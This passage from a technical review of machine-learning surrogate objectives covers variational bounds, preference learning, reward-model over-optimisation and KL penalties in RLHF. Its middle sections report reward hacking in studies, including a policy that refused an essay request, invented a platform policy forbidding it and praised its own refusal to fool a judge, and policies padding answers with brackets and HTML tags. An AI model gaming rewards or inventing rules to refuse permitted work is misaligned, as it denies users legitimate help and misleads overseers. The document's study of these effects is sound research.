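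The proposed fix, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), has three parts. An extra loss trains the encoder to give opposite means and equal variances for a user and a fictitious user whose preferences are swapped. A series of invertible transformations then turns the Gaussian distribution over z into a more flexible one, using separate inputs for information that reverses under the swap and information that doesn't. Finally, z rescales and shifts the reward model's internal representation of each answer, so that z's influence can vary between users.

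The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, with the share of active units in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary reward model | VPL | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, UF-P-2 | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| Llama 3B, UF-P-4 | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| Llama 8B, UF-P-2 | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| Llama 8B, UF-P-4 | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

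As expected, the collapsed models on UF-P-4 did no better than an ordinary reward model. More surprisingly, neither did VPL on UF-P-2, even though about 90% of its units were active. Counting active units can reveal complete collapse, but a high count doesn't show that z helps to predict anything. When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels, SPL without its third part kept 80% of its units active but was 58.1% accurate, compared with 61.4% for the full method.

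On UF-P-4 with the 8B model, the flexible distribution alone reached 59.1% accuracy in predicting users' choices, with 11% of units active. Adding the swap loss raised these figures to 62.1% and 94%. When the encoder saw only two to four comparisons per user, the improvement over an ordinary reward model was much smaller (58.1% against 56.9%). Real users don't fall into four neat types, and the accuracy figures measure predicted choices, not the answers of a policy trained on the rewards.

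### Does a policy that exploits its reward model do the same thing?

Standard RLHF has no exact counterpart to the rival model in the two-state example. The reference policy and the reward model stay frozen, so training cannot make the policy's target easier to match. VPL is a closer match because it trains the reward model and the encoder together.

Turner and colleagues' condition for a harmless gap carries over to policies, since a constant error in the reward doesn't change which policy is best. In both settings, an error causes damage when it varies with whatever training can change.

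But the two kinds of training select for errors of opposite sign, so they need different checks. The rival model's ELBO equals its log-likelihood, so comparing them doesn't reveal a problem. We can see what was lost only by comparing the rival with the better model. When a policy has exploited its reward model, the proxy and true rewards disagree on the policy's answers, so new human judgements of those answers can expose the problem.

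An over-optimised policy is more like Turner and colleagues' single-guess method. That method's objective was not a bound, and training found a spike where the objective was badly misleading. Averaging over a distribution removed the spike because it had so little mass. The KL penalty gives similar protection against an overrated answer if the answer is rare enough under the reference. In the three-response example at β = 1, lowering the fabrication's reference probability from one in a hundred to one in a million would reduce its share of the optimal policy from half to 0.01%.

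## Experiments with a known true reward: does the KL penalty protect?

A KL penalty could protect the true reward by keeping a policy from drifting far enough to exploit the proxy, but stopping the run early would do the same. The penalty would be more valuable if it produced a policy with a higher true reward than an unpenalised run ever reaches. Researchers have to measure the true reward throughout training to tell these benefits apart.

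### The gold-reward design

In a gold-reward experiment, researchers train the proxy on labels from a strong gold model. The gold model also scores the policy's answers, but those scores are never used in training. Because the labels are easy to produce, researchers can take the many measurements needed to see when the proxy and gold scores diverge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO or best-of-n sampling to optimise GPT-3 policies with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, which had already been fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

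One of their examples shows both over-optimisation and a limit of the design. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so a policy that learned to give that answer would count as an improvement.

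Gao and colleagues consider this gap between the labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may have correlated errors, and such an experiment cannot detect an error that the proxy and the gold model share.

Some tasks allow an exact true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a program that encodes the task's rules scores every answer, while a 4-billion-parameter policy trains on deliberately degraded versions of that program. In every replication run, training on one degraded version gave lower true reward than training on the exact program. Using an exact program removes doubts about the gold model, but it works only for tasks whose rules can be written as a program.

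### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy, and b is unrelated to the penalty weight β. A larger a makes the initial gain faster, and a larger b makes over-optimisation set in sooner. On these curves, the gain from best-of-n sampling falls back to zero at four times the KL at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

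The formulas were fitted to data rather than derived, and the second can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

The term a × d matches the square-root scaling derived earlier, in which independent normal errors slow the rise in true reward but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

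Larger proxies had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, a could stay constant across proxy sizes, so using a larger proxy mainly reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Improving the gold score and over-optimising both took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

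Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful budget to the amount of preference data. In their model, responses have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. However cleverly a policy uses the comparisons, it can do no better than pick the best of those responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then

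gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300 relevant comparisons, for example, increasing the KL budget beyond log 601, about 6.4 nats, cannot raise this ceiling further. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the scaling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The scaling explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of answers, so they don't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning behaves beyond the useful budget. The bound levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues fall, because it describes the best possible use of the data.

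### More proxy reward, but no more gold reward

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They varied β in one set of runs, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one, as the derivation of π* predicts. But the gold reward at that KL was the same for every β, so the extra proxy reward was all error.

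The penalty made the KL level off, and the gold score levelled off with it, at about the value an unpenalised run had when it reached the same KL. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping. The penalty helps if the KL settles near the point where the gold score peaks. But choosing a β that achieves this requires a measure of true reward, which would also show when to stop an unpenalised run.

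They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. In their runs it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, though they don't know why.

### Hacking at every penalty weight

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with larger models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, some of which generated written reasoning before giving a score. Policies trained against the judges without reasoning eventually received close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. With a larger judge, the gold score peaked higher and began to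 fall later.

They then added a KL penalty when training a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges. At penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the policy hacked the judge in much the same way as with no penalty.

These weights may have been weaker than they look. GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, so β sets how many standard deviations of score are needed to offset each nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, a trick that adds one standard deviation to the score can offset up to 10 nats, so the penalty would deter it only if the reference model produced it less than once in about 22,000 answers. As the answers in a group become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, and each point of score offsets more divergence. The sweep doesn't rule out that a much heavier penalty would prevent the hacking, perhaps by preventing most of the learning too.

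In the same study, policies trained against reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but the Llama policy did so with a trick that the gold judge failed to detect. Asked for an essay on habits for success, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this pattern consistently in more than 100 answers they read. The gold judge still gave the trick high scores after they rewrote its instructions to target it. GPT-4.1 did the same as the judge in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where it gave the policy a score of 89.6% on creative writing. Because the gold judge counted the trick as success, gold scores couldn't show whether a KL penalty would have helped.

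Two other studies had similar results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. A larger β kept KL lower but also limited the policy's exploration. The study's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate KL. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to find loopholes in simulated systems of rules, and a KL penalty changed their behaviour only slightly.

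### Large benefits on other tasks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with their own method. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The figures below are win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the share of test problems solved for GSM8K.

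| Task and proxy | Policy size | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
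| GSM8K, rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The judge on GSM8K was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answer. Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which raised its score while its accuracy fell, and the larger policy ended far below its starting point. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the larger policy improved by 18 points.

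Gradient regularisation leaves the policy free to move away from the reference. It subtracts a penalty from the training objective, equal to a multiple of the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy reward. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes in the parameters barely alter the reward.

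The argument that flat maxima are safer has two further steps. First, if the policy is at a flat maximum, similar answers from it should rarely get very different proxy scores. Second, if the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, any sharp difference in their proxy scores must be an error.

Ackermann and colleagues turn the last step into a bound. Suppose the true rewards of two answers within a distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ, and call such a pair sharp if their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. Then the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

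2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (probability of a sharp pair),

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and sharp pairs 10% of the time, the excess loss is at least 0.013 nats.

The proof that flat maxima make sharp pairs rare assumes that answers vary continuously with normally distributed noise, but language models don't produce text that way. The argument also doesn't cover errors shared by many similar answers. If a reward model overrates every fluent fabrication equally, the maximum is flat and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A small gradient is not always a good sign either, because a policy that has collapsed onto a single answer has a gradient of zero, however bad the answer is.

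The experiments support the method better than the theory does, but they have limitations. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results, so any bias it had would count as quality. The GSM8K results avoid this problem because the correct answers are known. But Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty on GSM8K, and they tried a second learning rate only for the runs without the penalty, so the comparison may understate how well a KL penalty can work.

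### A penalty that restores hacking

A KL penalty can also do harm by preserving the reference's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters multiplied single digits. There were 64 possible problems and 100 possible answers to each. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

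When a different wrong answer was accepted on each problem, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reduced the share of wrong answers among accepted ones to 2.5%. Because all the problems share the network's parameters, updates that make an answer less likely on the 63 problems where it is rejected also make it less likely on the one where it is accepted. This influence between problems disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

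A KL penalty with β = 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its original level, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. This happened because the formula for π* keeps the reference's mix of equally rewarded answers. If the verifier had accepted every answer, this mix would have given an accuracy of about 0.87. The rest of the drop came from answers that received no reward but that the penalty kept the policy producing.

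When the same error was accepted on all 64 problems, training on none of them made it less likely. With the learning rate tripled, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by an average of 60 percentage points. A policy that kept the reference policy's mix of accepted answers would have done much better in that case.

The experiment shows that a KL penalty can remove a beneficial side effect of training, but not that this is common in large models. Li and colleagues planted the errors during supervised training, and at the highest learning rates, even the error accepted on only one problem became more frequent.

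### What could reconcile the results

The results disagree partly because researchers measure the outcome at different times. The largest benefit of a KL penalty, 53.6 points on GSM8K, comes from comparing policies after training, when the unpenalised one had already collapsed. Stopping that run at its peak would have made the loss much smaller. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, using its win rate during training, and the benefit was 4 to 9 points.

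Those remaining points still conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that stopping training at the right time worked as well as a penalty. Some of the difference may be luck, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of β and kept the best. The best of five equally good but noisy runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Such luck is unlikely to explain the 8.6-point gain for the largest policy, for which they tried only two values.

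The difference in training algorithms may matter more. Gao and colleagues used PPO with clipping, whereas Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The KL penalty may have given Ackermann and colleagues' training stability that PPO already had, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The type of proxy also matters. On GSM8K, the same policies trained with the same β, and only the method of computing the correctness reward differed. The penalty raised the larger policy's accuracy by 53.6 points when the judge computed that reward, but lowered it by 0.5 points when rules did. A penalty has little to protect against when the proxy is nearly right. The rules were imperfect, though, because they awarded up to 3 points for format and only 2 for a correct answer, and the unregularised policy focused too much on format.

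Liu and colleagues found, however, that an exploitable judge is not enough to make the penalty useful. Their values of β look similar to those of Ackermann and colleagues, but the units differ. Ackermann and colleagues did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, so at β = 0.05 one point of reward offset 20 nats of KL divergence. The penalty would therefore deter a one-point trick only if the reference model used it less than once in about 485 million answers. Strange brackets and invented tags may well be that rare over a whole answer, but a trick closer to ordinary writing would be more common.

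The reference model affects both how much the KL penalty helps and how much it hurts. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the score of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose reference solved 3% of problems, by 7.9 points. It barely lowered the score of the larger model, whose reference solved 37.5%. When the reference is weak, the penalty discourages good answers as well as bad ones.

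Staying near the reference also helps only if the proxy is accurate there. For AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues trained the reward model on answers from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on answers from a pool of other models, so a policy could stay close to its reference and still produce answers unlike those the judges were trained on.

The amount of preference data is a less promising explanation. The AlpacaFarm reward models were trained on 43,000 to 86,000 comparisons, those of Gao and colleagues on 90,000, and the judges of Liu and colleagues on about 164,000 scored answers. If these counts are comparable and similar fractions of the data were relevant to each prompt, the logarithmic law implies that the useful KL budgets differ by at most about 1.3 nats.

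## Why a tighter bound or a more accurate reward model can train worse

Optimisers follow gradients, so a stand-in objective can be very close to the goal in value and still train a model badly. Its gradient may be too small, or too noisy to estimate from a practical number of samples. Either problem can appear when we tighten a variational bound or make a reward model rank answers more accurately.

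### What a tight bound leaves for the inference network to learn

As K grows, the importance-weighted bound approaches log p(x) whatever distribution q the inference network outputs, so a better q can barely raise it.

The two-state example shows how fast this happens. With q held at 50/50, replacing it with a perfect q would raise the bound by the whole gap. The table compares this maximum gain with the noise in a single estimate of the bound.

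| K | Gain from a perfect q (nats) | Standard deviation of one estimate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0018 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Going from 1 sample to 100 divides the possible gain by more than 100 but the noise by only about 12, so the ratio of gain to noise falls roughly tenfold.

Rainforth and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gradients. Software can average M separate gradient estimates, each built from K samples. The signal-to-noise ratios then scale as

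inference network: √(M/K)

generative model: √(M × K).

Raising M reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, so it helps both networks. Raising K reduces the noise by a factor of √K for both, but it also changes the objective. For the inference network, the average gradient shrinks like 1/K, faster than the noise does. For the generative model, the average gradient approaches the gradient of log p(x), which is generally not zero.

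Suppose the noise is normally distributed, the scaling is exact, M stays at 1, and both ratios equal 1 at K = 1. At K = 1, each estimate then has the right sign 84% of the time. At K = 100, the generative model's ratio is 10, and its estimates almost always have the right sign. The inference network's ratio is 0.1, and its estimates have the right sign only 54% of the time. Bringing that ratio back to 1 would require M = 100, or 10,000 samples in all.

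A larger K does improve the direction of the inference network's average gradient, which increasingly points towards the q that minimises the variance of the weights. This is the best q for estimating the likelihood. But a larger K also makes that direction harder to detect, so some intermediate value may work best.

### Looser objectives that beat the tight one

In their Gaussian test, Rainforth and colleagues moved each parameter slightly away from its known optimum and drew 10,000 gradient estimates at each setting, with K up to 1,000. The inference network's ratio followed the predicted rate from K = 1 onward. At large K, its gradient estimates matched the true direction no better than random vectors did. Estimates with a large K were worse even when measured against the average gradient at K = 1,000, so the improved target didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

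As K increased, the generative model's ratio fell and then rose. The average gradient at K = 1 had the opposite sign to its limit, so it had to pass through zero as K grew.

They proposed three objectives that keep more signal for the inference network:

- MIWAE averages M separate K-sample bounds, with both numbers above 1.
- CIWAE takes a weighted average of the ELBO and the importance-weighted bound, so the ELBO still supplies a gradient when the other one fades.
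- PIWAE trains the generative model on the tight bound and the inference network on the MIWAE objective, using the same samples.

The table gives test results on MNIST, with 64 samples per image for every method. The log-likelihood is an estimate from 5,000 samples.

| Training objective | 64-sample bound | Log-likelihood | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance-weighted bound, K = 64 | −86.11 | −84.52 | 1.59 |
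| MIWAE, M = 4, K = 16 | −85.60 | −84.56 | 1.04 |
| PIWAE, M = 4, K = 16 | −85.68 | −84.40 | 1.27 |
| CIWAE, 5% weight on the ELBO | −85.91 | −84.57 | 1.34 |
| ELBO, M = 64 | −86.69 | −86.21 | 0.47 |

The model in the first row was trained on the 64-sample bound, but the models in the next three rows all score higher on that bound. Their log-likelihoods don't differ significantly from the first model's, so the tight bound mainly harmed the inference network. The model trained on the ELBO has the smallest gap and by far the worst log-likelihood. Its gap may be small because ELBO training produces a simpler model, whose posterior is easier to approximate.

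In 2021, M'Charrak and three others at Oxford repeated the work of Rainforth and colleagues, adding Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. They also found that the new objectives brought the inference network closer to the true posterior.

### A better estimator for the same bound

In *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018), Tucker, Lawson and colleagues removed the problem without loosening the bound. They point out that a shrinking gradient is harmless if its noise shrinks faster, so the standard estimator causes the problem.

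That estimator relies on the reparameterisation trick, which writes each sample z as a function of random noise and the inference network's parameters. Changing those parameters affects a weight p(x,z)/q(z|x) both by moving z and by changing the density q assigns to a given z. The second effect contributes a term that adds a lot of noise to the gradient estimate. An earlier method dropped this term, which averages to zero when K = 1, but dropping it for larger K biases the gradient.

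Tucker and colleagues instead apply the trick a second time, which turns the density term into another effect of moving z. Most of the expression cancels, leaving

gradient = average of the sum over samples of (normalised weight)² × (change in log weight from moving z),

where the normalised weights add up to 1. Each is typically about 1/K, so each squared weight is about 1/K². Adding K such terms gives an average of order 1/K, as before. The noise, however, is of order √K/K², or K^(−3/2). Going from K = 1 to K = 100 now divides the signal by 100 and the noise by 1,000, so the ratio rises tenfold instead of falling tenfold. The estimator costs no more to compute, and when q equals the true posterior it returns exactly zero, with no noise.

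The ratio rose with K in the same kind of Gaussian test. The new estimator also gave better test results on MNIST, on Omniglot, and on a task of filling in the bottom half of a digit from the top half. But a high ratio alone doesn't make an estimator good, because one that always returned the same number would have an infinite ratio. Two biased estimators did better than the unbiased one at modelling whole MNIST digits but worse at completing half-digits. A related biased method also became unstable late in training on the half-digit task.

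### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

By 2024, researchers had noticed that more accurate reward models, meaning those that put a larger share of answer pairs in the right order, did not always produce better policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies with this finding, including *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen and colleagues, 2024). It offers an explanation based on reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores across the current policy's own answers to a prompt.

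The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Raising the logit of response y changes the mean reward at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − mean reward).

If all the likely responses score close to the mean, each of these terms is small and the objective is nearly flat. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can still produce a nearly flat objective.

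The table applies the formula to the three-response example, where the reference assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to the evasive, good and fabricated answers. Each reward runs from 0 to 1. The fourth column gives how fast the true reward (on its original scale) starts to rise, and the last column gives its value at the optimum as β approaches zero.

| Reward used (evasive, good, fabricated) | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial rise in true reward | Final true reward |
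| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward, rescaled (0.67, 1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 1 |
| Accurate but flat (0.98, 1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Less accurate (0, 1, 0.5) | 2 of 3 | 0.205 | 0.082 | 1 |
| Original proxy, rescaled (0, 0.2, 1) | 1 of 3 | 0.017 | 0.017 | −2 |

Training with the less accurate reward model starts about 70 times as fast as with the accurate but flat one, and three times as fast as with the true reward. The less accurate model wrongly scores fabrications above evasions, but fabrications are rare at first, and it separates the two common answers well. The flat model uses nearly all of its range to separate the rare answer from the common ones. A KL penalty wouldn't change these initial rates, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference.

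Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a given amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy, and for any network that generates text token by token, with or without a KL penalty.

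A small initial gradient doesn't prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly. The proof therefore also shows that higher derivatives are small, which keeps the parameters from moving far. The constant depends on how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs, so if that sensitivity grew during training, it could in principle make up for a low variance.

For policies with one logit per response, a second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training time with this model is proportional to one over the good answer's initial probability, so training is fast only if the policy already produces that answer fairly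 often.

### When a proxy beats the true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on AlpacaFarm to serve as the policy, and relabelled UltraFeedback's preference data with gold scores. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and UltraFeedback's answers, which came from other models. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as the gold reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale.

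| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the proxies raised the gold score more than the gold reward itself did, so a team with a small training budget would have done better with that proxy. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under proxies and sometimes fell.

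After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers designed to be both accurate and slow. These correlations also cover only a handful of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

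Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often produces the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first and hardly at all from the other. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies on UltraFeedback prompts with four public reward models, and which reward model produced the highest gold score depended on the policy. The training signal can also vanish when training makes a policy stop producing some answers, which the next section covers.

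### Ranking is enough for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no gradient, so the size of the differences between scores doesn't matter. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly always selects the best candidate, and Razin and colleagues prove that no other reward model can do better. Accuracy benchmarks should therefore predict success at best-of-n sampling better than they predict success at RLHF.

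Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four. The researchers also used each reward model to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen answers' average performance on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall.

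They also ran PPO from the same model with 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and about 60 after training with any reasonably good reward model that suited the policy. Within that group, the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the differences had little effect on the policy's average. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even if its benchmark score was high, and a lighter KL penalty didn't close the gap. Performance also fell when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

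These results agree with the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they don't isolate reward variance as the reason, because a reward model from another line might also rank the policy's answers less accurately. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

One part of the benchmark does measure separation, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores red far above green has high reward variance, but training on it would only make the policy's answers less varied.

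### Noise and flatness are different problems

A tighter bound can train worse because of how its gradient is estimated, and a better estimator solved this problem. The theorem of Razin and colleagues assumes exact gradients, so sampling more answers can't remove the delay it describes.

A small gradient also has different consequences in the two cases. The inference network's gradient shrinks because the bound is close to the likelihood and hardly depends on q any more. Slow learning then does little harm to the generative model, though it matters to anyone who wants to use the inference network itself. A flat reward model gives the policy a small gradient even when a better policy would have a much higher true reward.

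Multiplying all the rewards by a constant to reduce flatness would speed up training if the gradients were exact. The theorem excludes this by fixing the range of the rewards. In practice, the multiplication also scales the sampling noise by the same constant, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it didn't change the pattern.

GRPO's normalisation goes further because it rescales each group of answers separately. In the three-response example, 92% of groups of eight contain no fabrication. In those groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives the accurate flat reward exactly the same advantages as the true reward. So normalisation can remove some kinds of flatness, but it also gives tiny, meaningless score differences as much weight as meaningful ones. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held for GRPO as well as for RLOO, the simpler policy-gradient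 method they used in most experiments.

### High variance also speeds up reward hacking

Reward variance measures how fast a policy can learn from a reward model, but not whether it learns the right thing. Of the four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, scoring 65.4 on the first version of RewardBench against 90.9 for the best of the four, and training on it did not produce a higher gold score. In the three-response table, training on the original proxy raises the true reward at first, but the policy that maximizes the proxy always fabricates.

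Scaling up all the scores is the simplest way to increase variance, but it also weakens the KL penalty. Accuracy helps to limit the harm, since Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the initial policy. Since high variance shortens training, it is more useful to a developer who stops early than to one who trains for a long time.

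Variance can also come from something other than quality. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, consider a checker that gives a reward of 1 only if an answer is correct and in the required format. If the two are independent, the share of reward variance that reflects correctness is

(1 − c)/(1 − f × c),

where c is the probability of a correct answer and f the probability of the right format. With c at 50%, this share is 100% if every answer has the right format but only 53% if one in ten does. Much of the early learning signal may then just teach the format.

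### Multi-sample bounds for training reasoning

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought the importance-weighted bound into language-model training. Its method, JEPO, treats the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as a latent variable c. JEPO needs a reference answer a* for each prompt x but no checker, and it raises a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to a*. With one sample, the bound is the average of log π(a*|x,c) over chains of thought sampled from the model. With n samples, it averages the probabilities of a* before taking the logarithm.

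The single-sample bound penalizes bad chains heavily. Suppose half of a model's chains give a* a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.001. The true log-probability of a* is −0.80, but the single-sample bound is −3.51. Using two samples raises the bound to −2.15, and using four raises it to −1.21.

The tighter bound did help when Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. With four chains per update for both versions of the bound, the multi-sample version was noticeably better, and its test accuracy was similar to that of reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. When they varied n from 1 to 8, larger values gave a higher training reward at the same KL divergence. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with the multi-sample bound reached about 70% on the test set, modestly ahead of reinforcement learning with the checker.

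This doesn't contradict Rainforth and colleagues, because JEPO has no separate inference network. JEPO samples the chains from the model it is training, and the log-probability of a* depends on how that model reasons, however tight the bound is. The gradient for the chains therefore doesn't shrink to zero as n grows.

Gradient noise is still a concern. Text is discrete, so the reparameterisation trick isn't available, and the usual substitute multiplies the gradient of each chain's log-probability by a score that all n chains share. Tang and colleagues warn that the variance of this term tends to grow with n. They reduce it by subtracting from each chain's score the bound computed from the other chains, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. They didn't test beyond n = 8, so their results don't show where the extra noise would start to outweigh the benefit of a tighter bound. In one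 of the runs with different values of n, the checker's reward fell slightly late in training. They attribute this to the difference between raising the probability of one reference answer and satisfying a checker that accepts equivalent ones.

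## Experiments on the weight and schedule of the KL penalty

Anyone who trains with a KL term has to choose its weight and decide whether to change it during training. VAE researchers have experimented with both choices for about a decade. RLHF researchers use very similar formulas but want to avoid nearly the opposite failure.

### Keeping the KL of a VAE above zero

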